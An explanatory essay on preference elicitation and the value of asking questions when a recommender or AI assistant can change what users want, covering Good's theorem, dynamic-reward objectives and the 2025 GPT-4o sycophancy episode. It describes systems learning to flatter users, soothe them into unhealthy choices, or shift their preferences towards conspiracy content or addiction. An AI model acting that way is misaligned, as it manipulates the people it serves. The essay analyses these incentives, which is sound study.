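# Preference elicitation when the system changes the preferences it learns

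## What an answer about preferences is worth, and why a shift makes the sum ambiguous

Preference elicitation means learning what a person wants, by asking questions or observing choices, in order to decide on that person's behalf. A travel agent does it by asking whether a client minds night flights, and a website does it by having a new customer rate ten films before recommending others. Decision analysts, who help people think through hard choices, were writing about it by the 1970s. Computer scientists have since taken it up because one program may make decisions for many people every day.

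The program is often a recommender system, which chooses the films, songs, products or posts that a person sees. Many of these systems rely only on observed behaviour. *Understand your Users* (2025) explains that collaborative filtering, for example, uses past behaviour to suggest things that like-minded people enjoyed. Other recommenders also ask questions. In *Synthetic Dialogue Generation for Interactive Conversational Elicitation & Recommendation (ICER)*, Ryu, Hsu and colleagues (2025) built a film recommender that can ask whether the user wants something funnier or less violent than a given film. Language-model assistants that shop or book travel for people ask questions too.

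Answering a question takes a person's time once, but the answer can guide decisions for years. The usual way of calculating whether a question is worth asking assumes that the person's preferences stay the same. But a service that acts on what it has learned also decides what people see, which can change what they want. The value of the answer then depends on whether we measure it by the person's earlier or later preferences.

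### The value of one answer

The calculation starts from utility, a number for how good an outcome is for a person, judged by their own preferences. A system that does not know someone's utilities can assign probabilities to what they might be. It picks the option with the highest expected utility, which is the probability-weighted average of the option's possible utilities. An answer changes the probabilities and may change which option the system picks.

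The expected value of information (EVOI) of a question is the expected utility of the best decision after the answer minus the expected utility of the best decision now. Vendrov, Lu and colleagues (2020), in *Gradient-based Optimization for Bayesian Preference Elicitation*, define it for recommender systems. In slightly simpler notation, their definition is

$$\mathrm{EVOI}(q) = \sum_{r} P(r \mid q)\, \max_{x} \mathbb{E}[u(x) \mid r] \; - \; \max_{x} \mathbb{E}[u(x)]$$

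where $q$ is the question, $r$ a possible answer, $x$ an item the system could recommend and $u(x)$ its utility to the user. Nobody knows the answer beforehand, so the formula averages over the answers according to how likely each one is.

By this measure, a system can learn a lot from an answer that has no value. If it would recommend the same film whatever the user replied, the two terms are equal and the EVOI is zero. *Proactive Service Agents* (2026) makes the same point about software assistants in general: an answer cannot have positive value unless it changes a belief, a permission or the value of a later action. Vendrov and colleagues prefer EVOI to measures of information gain alone because often only a little of what a system could learn is relevant to the decision.

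A stopping rule determines when to stop asking questions, and the usual one compares the cost of another question with its EVOI. *Value of Information* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2026) applies this rule to language-model assistants. The assistant estimates the EVOI of each candidate question, subtracts a cost per question, and asks the question with the highest positive result. If no result is positive, it stops asking and acts. Higher stakes can justify a higher asking cost. In the paper's tests, a correct guess at an animal was worth 1 and a correct medical diagnosis 10, so the same doubt about the outcome could justify ten times the asking cost in the medical case. The rule matched or beat the best hand-tuned alternative in 18 of 20 conditions across different tasks and question costs.

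Similar rules exist outside preference elicitation. *Cost-minimising strategies for data labelling* (2007) compares the expected gain from further labelled examples with the price of the labels. *An Approximate Nonmyopic Computation for Value of Information* (2013) describes a known weakness in the simplest version of such rules, which values each observation as though the decision followed immediately. A decision maker who uses it acts at once if no single observation is worth making, even when two together would be.

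### Good's theorem

A theorem that the British mathematician I. J. Good published in 1967 implies that asking a question can never look like a mistake in advance if it takes no money, time or effort. As Skyrms states it in *The Value of Knowledge*, the expected utility of an informed decision, calculated beforehand, is at least as great as that of an uninformed one, and strictly greater if there is any chance that the information will affect the decision. Frank Ramsey had already sketched a version in unpublished notes of the 1920s, and *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence* (Torsell, 2024) points to another in a paper that Hosiasson published in 1931.

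The proof is that someone who decides without looking must choose one act for every possible result, whereas someone who looks can choose the best act for each. Ahmed and Salow, in *Don't Look Now*, compare this to a government that wants to maximize total income. It can do at least as well by choosing a tax regime for each State as by choosing one for the whole United States, because it can always choose the same regime for all fifty. In the formula for EVOI, this means that the average of the maxima is never smaller than the maximum of the averages. The guarantee holds only in expectation, so a tip about a horse may still mislead the person who listens to it.

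The theorem holds only under several conditions. Looking must be free, and Ahmed and Salow count time and lost opportunities as costs along with money. The decision maker must be certain that they will update by Bayes's rule and then choose the best act. The theorem fails for Skyrms's imagined compulsive loser, who learns correctly and then picks the worst option available. Looking must also not change whatever success depends on. Skyrms illustrates this with an Abbott and Costello film in which Costello has to keep a match dry and lights it to check, so it can't be used again.

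Ahmed and Salow find a less obvious problem when the possible results of looking overlap. Imagine a clock face with sixty positions and no markings. When the hand points to 53, a glance can establish only that it is at 52, 53 or 54. Two of those three are even, so the glance favours "even" although the position is odd, and at every even position it favours "odd". Someone who can buy a bet on odd or on even for 60 cents, which pays a dollar if it wins, would do better not to look. Ahmed and Salow acknowledge that philosophers dispute this account of what a person learns from a glance, but they think a supposed platitude should not depend on how that dispute is resolved.

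The proof uses the same utility function before and after the observation, an assumption so basic that it is easy to miss. London and Mohseni (2025), in *Learning the Value of Value Learning*, point out that the standard arguments for maximizing expected utility presume a stable set of values. This assumption matters a great deal in preference elicitation, because the system is uncertain about the utility function itself. The usual treatment assumes that a person's preferences, like the position of the clock hand, exist before the question is asked and stay the same after the system has acted.

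### A film service with fixed preferences

Suppose a film service shows each user one film, either a comedy or a documentary, every evening for 100 evenings. Of the users, 60% prefer comedies and 40% prefer documentaries, but the service doesn't know which kind any particular user prefers. A film scores 1 if it matches the user's preference and 0 if it doesn't. The service can ask each user one question, which the user answers truthfully. Asking it subtracts 10 from that user's total score.

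For a single evening, the service's best choice without an answer is a comedy, which gives a match with probability 0.6. With an answer, a match is certain. The EVOI is 1 − 0.6 = 0.4, far below the 10 deducted for asking, so the service should not ask. If it recalculates the value each evening for that evening alone, it will never ask. Yet over all 100 evenings, the answer raises the expected total from 60 to 100, a gain of 40, and the 10 is deducted only once.

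That 40 is the amortized value of the answer, meaning its value summed over all the later decisions that use it. By this measure, asking is worthwhile once the answer will serve for more than 10 / 0.4 = 25 evenings.

Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Learning What to Ask for Tomorrow*, study the effect in agents that run errands on the web for the same person over a long period. In their example, asking about a seat preference lowers utility by 0.15, and knowing it adds 0.05 to each relevant booking. One booking doesn't justify the question, but four bookings do because they gain 0.20 in total. In their benchmark of synthetic users, 576 missing preferences were worth acquiring and within the question budget over 20 tasks. Of these, 198 (34.4%) were worth asking about only because the answers could be reused. An agent that valued questions by the current task alone acquired 10 of the 198,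 while one that also counted future tasks acquired 159. Among users who had such preferences, counting future tasks also raised total net utility slightly, from 13.462 to 13.725.

Asking about everything can still be worse than asking nothing. In the same benchmark, over 10 tasks, an agent that asked every permitted question ended with 4.918 after costs, while an agent that asked nothing ended with 6.289. Wang and colleagues also computed an ideal policy using the hidden answers and the coming tasks, and it acquired only 89 of the 198.

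Wang and colleagues use synthetic users whose preferences stay fixed, but acknowledge that real people change their minds and that stored preferences may become stale. This problem is inherent in amortization, because the more evenings it takes for the benefit of a question to make up for the burden of asking it, the longer the user's preferences have to stay the same.

### The same service when it changes its users

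Now suppose the service can change what people like. It shows comedies to every user it has not asked, since that is its best guess. Documentary-lovers who see only comedies come to prefer comedies after 20 evenings, but they would have kept their old taste if the service had shown them documentaries. Comedy-lovers do not change. The change in the documentary-lovers is an induced preference shift, which means that the system's own actions change what a person wants.

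If the service asks, all users get films they like on all 100 evenings, nobody's preferences change, and the total per user is 100. If it doesn't ask, the total for each comedy-lover is still 100. The disagreement is only over the documentary-lovers, who each watch 100 comedies, disliking the first 20 and enjoying the other 80.

Every comedy is a mismatch by the preferences this user had at the start, so the total is 0. The average over all users is then 0.6 × 100 + 0.4 × 0 = 60, and the answer is worth 100 − 60 = 40.

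If each evening is scored by the preferences the user holds that evening, there are 20 mismatches and 80 matches. The average becomes 0.6 × 100 + 0.4 × 80 = 92, and the answer is worth 8.

All 100 comedies, including the 20 the user disliked at the time, match the user's final preferences. The average is 100, and the answer is worth nothing.

| Preferences that do the judging | Documentary-lover, no question | Average user, no question | Average user, question | Worth of the answer | Verdict at a cost of 10 |
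|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Those held at the start | 0 | 60 | 100 | 40 | Ask |
| Those held each evening | 80 | 92 | 100 | 8 | Do not ask |
| Those held at the end | 100 | 100 | 100 | 0 | Do not ask |

Asking is worthwhile by a margin of 30 under the initial preferences, but not under the others. People can therefore agree about the films, the users and the speed of the change and still disagree about whether to ask.

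An uncomfortable consequence of the evening-by-evening figure is that the faster the service wears down a taste, the less it gains by finding out that the taste exists. If the shift takes $k$ evenings instead of 20, the answer is worth 0.4$k$. Asking subtracts 10 from that value, so the question is worth asking only when $k$ is more than 25.

The zero for final preferences comes from judging each history by the taste the user has at the end of it. The documentary-lover whom the service asked still loves documentaries at the end, the one it did not ask loves comedies, and each is content with their own history. The zero therefore does not mean that one person compared the two histories and liked them equally. If the comedy-loving taste had to judge both histories, the 100 documentaries would all count as mismatches, and acting on the answer would lose 40 on average.

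Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, supply a notation that keeps the sums apart. They write $\theta_t$ for a person's state at time $t$, and $a_t$ for what the system does then. The next state, $\theta_{t+1}$, depends on both $\theta_t$ and $a_t$, as well as on the rest of the world. A function $R_\theta(a)$ gives the worth of an action $a$ in the eyes of someone in state $\theta$. Leaving out the rest of the world for simplicity, the totals over $H$ evenings are

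- by initial preferences, $\sum_{t=0}^{H-1} R_{\theta_0}(a_t)$
- by the preferences held each evening, $\sum_{t=0}^{H-1} R_{\theta_t}(a_t)$
- by final preferences, $\sum_{t=0}^{H-1} R_{\theta_H}(a_t)$

When preferences are fixed, $\theta_0$, $\theta_t$ and $\theta_H$ are equal and give the same total, so people who work on ordinary elicitation have not needed to choose among them.

Carroll and colleagues deny that a more complete model, with the preference state included, would settle which course is best, and they seem to be right. A model could predict every $\theta_t$ perfectly and still leave open which $\theta$ should score which evening. Somebody has to specify the governing preferences, which are the ones used for scoring. Once they are specified, every course of events again has a single total, and Good's theorem applies to those totals. In the film service, a free and truthful answer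 is worth 40, 8 or 0, provided that giving it changes nobody, and its value is never negative to a service that makes the best use of it. The theorem does not determine which of the totals to use.

The service in this example changes people's preferences by accident. Carroll and colleagues also prove that, under certain conditions, a system does better on its own objective if it changes them, but the sum is ambiguous even without that incentive.

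### Other reasons for a change of choice

Suppose a user who answered "documentaries" in January is choosing comedies by March. The cause could be an induced shift, learning, natural drift or a faulty answer, and these call for different treatment.

The user may have learned something about the options. Someone who thought all comedies were slapstick might see a dry one and like it because it makes her think, which is why she always liked documentaries. She still wants the same thing from a film, although her choices have changed. London and Mohseni discuss a related case, in which people work out their own values in more detail. An arborist and a baker quarrel over a rare orange until they realize that the arborist mainly wants the seeds and the baker the rind. London and Mohseni distinguish this refinement from experiences that transform what a person values.

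They also impose a condition on refinement, which is suggestive as a test but not sufficient by itself. A rational agent's present valuation of an option should equal the valuation she expects to have after thinking about it more carefully, so she cannot foresee whether the thinking will raise or lower it. The film service can foresee exactly where its documentary-lovers will end up, which suggests that their change is not refinement. But a service may also foresee that a user will enjoy a film she has never heard of, and in that case she is learning something the service could already predict. Carroll and colleagues' notation doesn't separate the two cases either, because $\theta_t$ covers a person's beliefs and emotions as well as her preferences. Discovering a dry comedy and losing a taste for documentaries both appear as a move from one $\theta$ to another.

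Tastes can also drift naturally, which Carroll and colleagues define as the change that would occur under an imaginary policy in which the system does nothing. For example, a documentary-lover might have a baby and want only comedies by the twentieth evening. Suppose that every documentary-lover drifts to comedies after 20 evenings, whatever the service shows. If the service expects this and plans for it, the answer is again worth 40, 8 or 0 by initial, current or final preferences. The totals are therefore not enough to tell whether the service caused the change. That requires checking whether a documentary-lover who gets documentaries still turns to comedies, as she would under natural drift but not under an induced shift.

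If a service does not expect the drift, acting on a truthful answer can do harm. It keeps showing documentaries until the hundredth evening, and the average, measured by each evening's preferences, falls to 0.6 × 100 + 0.4 × 20 = 68. If it had never asked, the average would have been 92. Collecting more records of the same age does not help. *The Confidence Gate Theorem* (2026) distinguishes this problem from having too little data about a new user, since even plentiful old observations can mislead after conditions change.

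Answers are also noisy, because people misread questions, press the wrong button, or rate a film in a bad mood. *Understand your Users* reports a distinction, dating from 2006, between this natural noise and the malicious noise of deliberate manipulation. The standard theory handles noise well enough. Vendrov and colleagues, for instance, let the simulated user pick the better of two items more often than the worse one, with adjustable randomness. In the film service with fixed preferences, if a fraction $e$ of users give the wrong answer, the answer is worth 0.4 − $e$ an evening. With 10% errors, the total over 100 evenings falls from 40 to 30, and the question is still worth asking. With 30% errors, it only just breaks even. At 40%, the answer is worthless, because after the reply "documentaries" the user is as likely to prefer comedies as not. *CAPTURE* (2026), a study of memory in personal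 assistants, has a similar model of clarifying questions, in which an assistant that always asks incurs a fixed penalty for the question plus the error rate of the answers.

A real service's records don't separate these explanations. *MEMOIR* (2026) scores preference drift in Amazon reviews from behaviour alone, combining how much the mix of product categories changes from one period to the next, how much a user's average rating varies, and what share of the items is new to that user. A user could get a high score by discovering a genre, having a baby, following the site's own suggestions or rating carelessly. *Measuring the stability and plasticity of recommender systems* (2025) makes a similar point about recommendation data in general, which mixes changes in users with changes to the system, such as a new interface, and with outside events. Distinguishing natural drift from an induced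 shift requires a comparison with what the same person would have come to want without the service, but the service's log only records what happened with it.

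## The view that present wants should govern

By the sixtieth evening, the documentary-lover whom the film service never asked has come to enjoy comedies. Suppose the service now finds an old record of her taste for documentaries and switches her back to them for her own good. She could fairly object that she is the one watching, and that a taste she no longer has doesn't justify spoiling her evening. This objection is the strongest argument for scoring each evening by the preferences held that evening. The person living through a moment has authority over it, and overriding her for her own good is paternalism, even if the reason is her earlier wishes.

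Carroll and colleagues describe a harder conflict of the same kind. Alice, who has health problems, asks her AI assistant to help her eat better and to refuse any later request for unhealthy food. Later she tells it to disregard that instruction and order fast food. Alice foresaw the second request and tried to block it in advance, which the documentary-lover never did. But suppose she remembers her resolution and has decided against it. An assistant that still refuses her would be putting a preference she no longer holds ahead of the one she has now.

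Another argument, a practical one, is that present wants are the only ones anyone can check, by asking the person or watching what she does. Records of earlier wants go out of date, and later wants can only be forecast. A service that follows present wants also doesn't have to work out which of a person's changes in preference were legitimate, or what she would have been like without the service.

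### Judging in retrospect

A variant of the view gives authority to the person's final preferences. Someone who hated her first month of piano lessons may be glad of them ten years later, when she knows things about them that no beginner could. Carroll and colleagues trace this variant to the belief that people generally refine their wants over time, which would make the last evaluation the best one. They also cite a test from the philosopher L. A. Paul and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein, who hold that a nudge is legitimate if it leaves the person better off by her own later judgment.

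People can judge piano lessons fairly well in hindsight because the teacher didn't choose the exercises to make them grateful. A system that optimizes the final verdict may choose its actions to make that verdict favorable. In Carroll and colleagues' continuation of Alice's story, the assistant has learned in training that soothing her worries about health produces more satisfaction than endlessly encouraging good habits. So it soothes her, she eats badly without guilt, and she really does end up satisfied. Her verdict is sincere, but the assistant produced it through the same conduct she is judging.

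### What recommenders and chatbots optimize

Companies' training methods amount to a theory of whose preferences count, though few companies set out to implement one. Reinforcement learning trains a system by trial and error to maximize its total reward over a series of steps. In recommenders trained this way, the reward at each step is usually engagement, such as a click, from the user as she is at that moment. Carroll and colleagues therefore treat these recommenders as approximately maximizing the sum of the user's satisfaction at each step, judged by the preferences she has then. The approximation is loose because people often click on things they don't want.

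In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people read finished chatbot answers and pick the ones they prefer, and the developer trains the model to produce answers that such people would pick. The reader judges an answer in the state of mind it leaves her in. If each word counts as a step, her choice is a retrospective judgment of a very short history, and flattery or a confident tone may help an answer get chosen. Carroll and colleagues point out that a whole answer can equally well count as one step. The same training then maximizes approval of the next answer, without regard to anything that happens afterward. They present both comparisons as similarities that depend on idealized assumptions, such as that every reader starts each answer in the same frame of mind.

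Commercial products mix the two methods. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes how Meta improved the AI characters that people chat with on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger, with the stated goal of engagement. The main reward came from trained annotators' rankings of alternative replies, supplemented by predictions of user behaviour, such as whether someone would continue the conversation within ten minutes. Seven of the eight models released after the public launch raised engagement in week-long controlled tests, by up to 8.8% in breadth and 19.4% in depth. These figures measure how much people used the characters, not whether the characters changed what people wanted.

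Personal assistants come close to this view in a different way. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) describes them as aiming to satisfy the preferences they currently infer, and objects that this ignores later changes in the user and in society.

### A decision process in which the reward changes

The standard model for this kind of training is the Markov decision process. It has a set of situations $s$, a set of actions $a$, a rule for how each action leads from one situation to the next, and a reward function that scores every step. A policy is a rule for choosing actions, and the horizon $H$ is the number of steps over which the rewards add up. The best policy has the highest expected total reward.

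Carroll and colleagues extend it to what they call a dynamic-reward Markov decision process by adding the changing state of mind $\theta_t$ and the reward functions $R_\theta$ that scored the film service. Bob as he is today can then score a video that he will see next year, and so can Bob as he will be next year. The totals by current and by final preferences are here called the *real-time* and the *final-reward* objective:

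$$U_{\mathrm{RT}} = \sum_{t=0}^{H-1} R_{\theta_t}(s_t, a_t, s_{t+1}), \qquad U_{\mathrm{final}} = \sum_{t=0}^{H-1} R_{\theta_H}(s_t, a_t, s_{t+1})$$

Under the *myopic* objective, the system picks the action with the highest $R_{\theta_t}(s_t, a_t, s_{t+1})$ for the current step and disregards the rest.

The choice of objective is easy in cases where one policy is best according to any preferences the person could come to have. Carroll and colleagues call a case normatively ambiguous when no such policy exists. The film service with a documentary-lover is an example. The best schedule is a hundred documentaries according to her original taste and a hundred comedies according to the taste she might acquire, so no schedule is best by both.

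### Bob and the conspiracy content

In Carroll and colleagues' main example, a system chooses at each step between showing Bob conspiracy content, which makes him a conspiracy theorist, and doing nothing, which returns him to his natural state. Natural Bob scores doing nothing at 10 and the conspiracy content at −100. Converted Bob scores the content at 100 and doing nothing at −100. Each Bob applies his scores to every step, including those when he would be in the other state of mind.

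Bob starts in his natural state. The first piece of content therefore scores −100 by the real-time objective, and every later piece scores 100.

| Steps | Do nothing | Always show the content, real-time score | Always show the content, final-reward score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | −100 | 100 |
| 2 | 20 | 0 | 200 |
| 3 | 30 | 100 | 300 |
| 10 | 100 | 800 | 1,000 |

A system that maximizes the real-time objective converts Bob if there are three or more steps. A system that maximizes the final-reward objective converts him even if there is only one, because that objective gives no weight to the preferences he has before the conversion, when he objects to it.

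Most readers will feel that something has gone wrong here, but we can't identify what from the numbers alone. Carroll and colleagues give exactly the same numbers to another case, in which Diana is tired and scrolling on the couch, and an AI trainer can nudge her to exercise. Tired Diana doesn't want nudges, while energized Diana wants them even for when she is tired. Many people who would protect Bob would nudge Diana. But the two cases are mathematically identical, so an objective defined only on the mathematics must treat them alike. The real-time objective favors influence in both, so a defender who likes the result for Diana must accept the one for Bob or appeal to something besides the scores.

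### Long horizons and short ones

Carroll and colleagues say that an objective creates an influence incentive when every policy that is best by that objective makes the person's preferences change differently than they would have if the system had done nothing. The definition includes unintended side effects.

They prove that long horizons create such an incentive in a simple class of cases. The process is finite and leaves nothing to chance, the person has two possible states of mind, and once the system has moved her to the second she cannot return. Let $\bar r_{\text{shifted}}$ be an average reward per step that the system can obtain after the shift, as the shifted person scores it, and $\bar r_{\text{original}}$ the best average it can obtain without a shift, as the original person scores it. If

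$$\bar r_{\text{shifted}} - \bar r_{\text{original}} > \varepsilon$$

for some positive $\varepsilon$, then at any sufficiently long horizon every policy that is best by the real-time objective brings about the shift. The proof is short. Getting to the shifted state costs a fixed amount, while the advantage of being there grows with every step, so it eventually outweighs the cost. (Bob can change back, so the theorem doesn't strictly cover him, but the arithmetic is similar.)

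The same reasoning justified the film service's question, except that the loss came from asking the user rather than changing her. Asking and changing can be competing options. In the original example, a matched comedy and a matched documentary both score 1, so the service gains nothing by converting a user whose taste it knows. Suppose instead that it scores viewing time, and that people who like comedies watch them to the end while people who like documentaries tend to doze off. A matched comedy then scores 1.2 and a matched documentary 1. Converting a documentary-lover takes 20 evenings that score zero, and each evening after that scores 1.2. Over $H$ evenings, conversion scores 1.2($H$ − 20) and showing her documentaries scores $H$, so conversion scores higher when $H$ exceeds 120.

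Over a horizon of 200 evenings, the service therefore maximizes the real-time objective by showing everyone comedies. It would do so whatever reply it got to its question, so the answer is worth nothing under that objective. The same answer would be worth 80 if judged by users' initial tastes.

Making a system look only a step or two ahead prevents some influence on users' preferences but can cause other influence. A system can't learn a twenty-step plan if training rewards it for one step at a time, and a myopic system would leave natural Bob alone because the first piece of content scores −100. In a second example from Carroll and colleagues, however, a recommender chooses between ordinary news and clickbait. A trusting user scores clickbait higher at the moment of choice, but afterwards she is disillusioned about the quality of the recommendations and gives everything the recommender shows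 her a lower score. A myopic recommender serves the clickbait and changes her. A recommender with a longer horizon takes the lost trust into account and serves news, except at the last step, when there is no later trust to lose.

Lengthening a recommender's horizon can therefore remove one kind of influence and introduce another. According to Carroll and colleagues, YouTube explored longer horizons partly to avoid clickbait. They also raise the hypothetical risk that a horizon long enough for a recommender to give up clickbait may also be long enough for it to learn to cultivate addiction.

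It is also hard to tell how far ahead a system optimizes. In 2016, YouTube picked videos by predicted watch time for the whole session. Each choice was myopic in form, but the prediction already included what the user and the recommender would do next. Carroll and colleagues show that if a company repeatedly retrains such a predictor on data from its own recommendations, and the predictions are accurate enough, the recommender converges on the policy that full long-horizon training would have found. Real predictions are noisier and audiences change, so nobody knows how closely deployed recommenders approach that policy.

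### When liking something makes people like it more

The examples so far simply stipulate that a person changes. Dean and Morgenstern (2022), in *Preference Dynamics Under Personalized Recommendations*, work out what follows from a rule for how the change happens. They represent a person's preferences by an arrow $p$ of length 1 and each item by an arrow $q$ of length 1, whose directions stand for attributes such as genre or theme. The person's affinity for the item is $p^\top q$, the cosine of the angle between the arrows. It is 1 if they coincide, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they are opposite. After each showing, the preferences move:

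$$\tilde p_{t+1} = p_t + \eta\,(p_t^\top q)\,q, \qquad p_{t+1} = \frac{\tilde p_{t+1}}{\lVert \tilde p_{t+1} \rVert}$$

The step size $\eta$ sets how impressionable the person is, and the division restores the arrow to length 1. Her preferences turn further towards an item she already likes and further away from one she dislikes, an effect known in psychology as biased assimilation.

If the service shows the same item over and over, the affinity $a_t = p_t^\top q$ never changes sign, and its size follows from

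$$a_t^{-2} = 1 + (1+\eta)^{-2t}\,\bigl(a_0^{-2} - 1\bigr)$$

(This is the exponent in Dean and Morgenstern's proof. Their statement of the proposition gives it as $-t$ for a fixed step size.) If the step size is 0.1 and someone starts out almost indifferent, with an affinity of 0.10, the bracket is 99. Her affinity rises to 0.25 after 10 showings, about 0.74 after 25, and 0.996 after 50. Someone who starts at −0.10 is just as close to indifference, but her affinity falls to −0.996 after 50 showings.

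Maximizing liking is therefore almost trivial in this model, because the system needs to know only whether the person initially likes or dislikes an item. Dean and Morgenstern prove that if the person likes an item at all and the system keeps repeating it, the total shortfall from perfect liking stays below a fixed bound, however long the service runs.

This removes most of the reason to ask people detailed questions. Suppose a user has an affinity of 0.10 for one kind of film and 0.90 for another, and the service can learn which is which by asking her. If her tastes were fixed, each showing of the better kind would gain 0.8 over the worse, for a total of 80 over 100 showings and 800 over 1,000. If her tastes change as described above, her liking falls short of perfect by a total of about 18 with the worse kind and 0.6 with the better. Her answer is then worth about 18, whether over 100 showings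 or 1,000, because after about fifty showings she likes whichever kind the service picked.

The service must not mistake dislike for liking, since it would then show her something she dislikes more and more. It can avoid this mistake without asking her anything. Dean and Morgenstern give a procedure for two items that point in sufficiently different directions, one she likes and one she dislikes. The system picks one at random, shows it for a trial period and adds up her noisy reactions. If the sum is negative, it switches to the other item for good. The trial itself helps, because if she dislikes the first item, seeing it moves her preferences towards the second.

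The policy has a side effect across a whole population, which Dean and Morgenstern call mode collapse. If the service gives each user the closest available item, the preferences of all the users near that item converge on it, and their differences disappear. Dean and Morgenstern conclude that maximizing liking is an unsatisfying goal and try to keep preferences stationary instead, which is closer to the view that the original answers should govern.

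The model describes one mechanism in theory and doesn't estimate how strong it is in real audiences. Dean and Morgenstern acknowledge that people also get bored with repetition, which has the opposite effect. If a user got bored, the fixed recommendation would fail, and the service would have to learn more than the sign of her preference. The field experiments discussed later are a better guide to how malleable people are. The model does show that a system can satisfy every present want ever more fully while taking less and less account of what the person wanted.

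### The GPT-4o update

OpenAI's April 2025 update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, went wrong by optimizing for approval. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that, to please users, the new version flattered them, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger, urged impulsive actions and reinforced negative emotions. The company completed the release on Friday 25 April, recognized by Sunday that the behaviour was wrong, and began restoring the previous version on Monday.

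One of the update's several changes was a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that user feedback probably amplified the shift because it can favour agreeable answers. Before release, the model did well in automated evaluations, and users in a small trial seemed to like it, but some expert testers felt that its behaviour was slightly off. OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy at that stage, so it gave more weight to the users' reactions and released the model. It later said that this was the wrong decision.

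If present wants should govern, it is hard to say why releasing the update was a mistake. The trial users approved of it. The experts who hesitated were outsiders to those conversations, and following their advice would have meant withholding something people liked. A defender of the view can reply that OpenAI also looked at user feedback before it reversed its decision, so some users may have changed their minds. Even so, users' approval as they read the responses was a poor guide to whether OpenAI should release the model. The episode doesn't show that the update changed anyone's lasting preferences, because OpenAI reports no measurements of them.

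In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, its first account of the problem, OpenAI blamed too much focus on short-term feedback and promised to weigh long-term satisfaction heavily. By Carroll and colleagues' analysis, this is a sensible remedy for failures like clickbait. But it also lengthens the horizon over which the system optimizes, which gives the system more to gain from changing what satisfies people.

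People do not always vote for flattery, either. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) graded the answers in three large sets of human comparisons. People preferred the more agreeable answer more often than the less agreeable one, by 10.6 percentage points in one set, 8.6 in the second and 1.5 in the third. Much of this gap came from cases where the user was right and agreement was appropriate. The sets differed sharply where the user was wrong. When users made mistaken moral and interpersonal claims, voters on Chatbot Arena, an open website where people compare models, favoured the more agreeable answer by 23.4 points. Participants in Community Alignment, which sampled people in five countries to study diverse values, slightly favoured the less agreeable one. People's approval evidently depends on who is voting and what they think the vote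 is for.

In the same study, placing a profile of the user just before her question raised inappropriate agreement by 6.97 points across 14 models. This suggests that an assistant that knows more about what someone thinks is somewhat more likely to agree with her when she is wrong.

### What defenders can reply

Many defenders will say that their view gives authority to what people want, not to clicks or thumbs ratings. A click on a misleading headline shows only that the headline got someone to click. A recommender could instead ask users whether they were glad to have seen something. Nie and colleagues' experience supports the general idea. They found behavioural signals so noisy, even after heavy filtering, that they relied mainly on annotators' considered preferences. Better signals would probably have helped with GPT-4o, and they would help with clickbait to the extent that people click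 on it without really wanting it.

They would not help Bob. Once he is a conspiracy theorist, he sincerely reports the 100, and more accurate measurement would only confirm it. Dean and Morgenstern's model likewise scores the user's true affinity at every step, yet the service still shapes her preferences.

A bolder defender accepts the result and argues that, if the numbers are right, Bob's later satisfaction outweighs his earlier distaste, and our discomfort is just disapproval of conspiracy theorists. Carroll and colleagues answer that the sum makes sense only if satisfaction adds up over time and if 100 from converted Bob is on the same scale as −100 from natural Bob. Philosophers and economists dispute both assumptions. Asking Bob to set the scale raises a further difficulty. If natural Bob learned that converted Bob's 100 per step would outweigh his objection, he could increase the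 objection in proportion to the horizon. Converted Bob could then raise his own figure in reply, and the exchange would have no natural stopping point.

Another of their examples shows the view failing by its own standard. Again there are two states of mind and two actions. In the original state, the person scores the system doing nothing at 5 and influencing her at 0. In the influenced state, she scores them at 25 and 20. In both states she prefers, by 5 points, that the system do nothing. Yet over ten steps, leaving her alone yields a real-time total of 50, while influencing her nine times and then stopping yields 0 + 8 × 20 + 25 = 185. The best policy by the real-time objective therefore does what she doesn't want at nine of the ten steps, because she scores both actions higher once she has been influenced.

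This seems to be a decisive objection to maximizing the sum, but not to the argument from paternalism. That argument gave each person authority over her own moment. It did not imply that a system may overrule her now to create someone easier to please later, and Bob's conversion also begins by overruling him. A defender can therefore stop maximizing the sum but still respect each person's authority, by having the system do what the person wants at each step. In practice this is the myopic objective, applied to wants instead of clicks. A system that follows it leaves natural Bob alone and never influences the woman whose two selves both object.

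A system that follows present wants still serves clickbait to anyone who really prefers it at that moment. And if people respond as Dean and Morgenstern suppose, giving a user the item she likes best at each step moves her preferences towards the nearest item in the catalogue. This happens even though she likes each item when she sees it and the system does not overrule her at any step.

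## The view that the original answers should govern

A film service that follows its users' present tastes is guided by something it is changing, but it could use their original answers instead. The answers the documentary-lover gave before her first evening are the only statement of her taste that the service can't have influenced, and she signed up on that basis. If she asked for documentaries and got comedies because the service predicted she would come to like them, she can justly complain that it didn't do what she asked, even though she did come to like them.

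There is also an argument about incentives. A system that maximizes a score gains by changing someone's preferences only if the change affects the score. If her first answers score everything that happens afterwards, the system seems to have no reason to change what she wants. Carroll and colleagues call the resulting total the *initial-reward* objective:

$$U_{\mathrm{IR}} = \sum_{t=0}^{H-1} R_{\theta_0}(s_t, a_t, s_{t+1})$$

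This objective differs from the real-time objective only in using $\theta_0$, the person's state of mind at the start, instead of $\theta_t$, their state of mind at step $t$. It protects natural Bob because his original objection to the conspiracy content counts at every step, which makes doing nothing the best choice at any horizon.

A common plan for building AI systems has the same form. Developers learn a model of what people want, then train the system to score well by that model over many steps. Carroll and colleagues liken this to the initial-reward objective, assuming that the learning stage doesn't change people's preferences. A clear example would be an assistant that interviewed its user once and then trained on long simulated conversations, scored by her answers.

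### Alice and the Sirens

Alice asked her assistant to refuse to order fast food because she expected to be tempted. If her present wants govern, the assistant should set aside that instruction and order the food, which is what she asked it not to do.

Ulysses did much the same when he had his sailors tie him to the mast, so that he could hear the Sirens without steering towards them. Medical ethicists call such an arrangement a Ulysses contract. Having more options is usually better, but Elster argues in *Ulysses Revisited* that people sometimes benefit from having fewer.

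*Binding the Self* (2023) proposes that the earlier instruction has authority only insofar as it expresses the values the person still holds better than her later request does. If Alice still cares about her health and is merely hungry and tired, the assistant should refuse. If she has decided on reflection that she would rather eat what she likes and accept the risk, the assistant should order the food.

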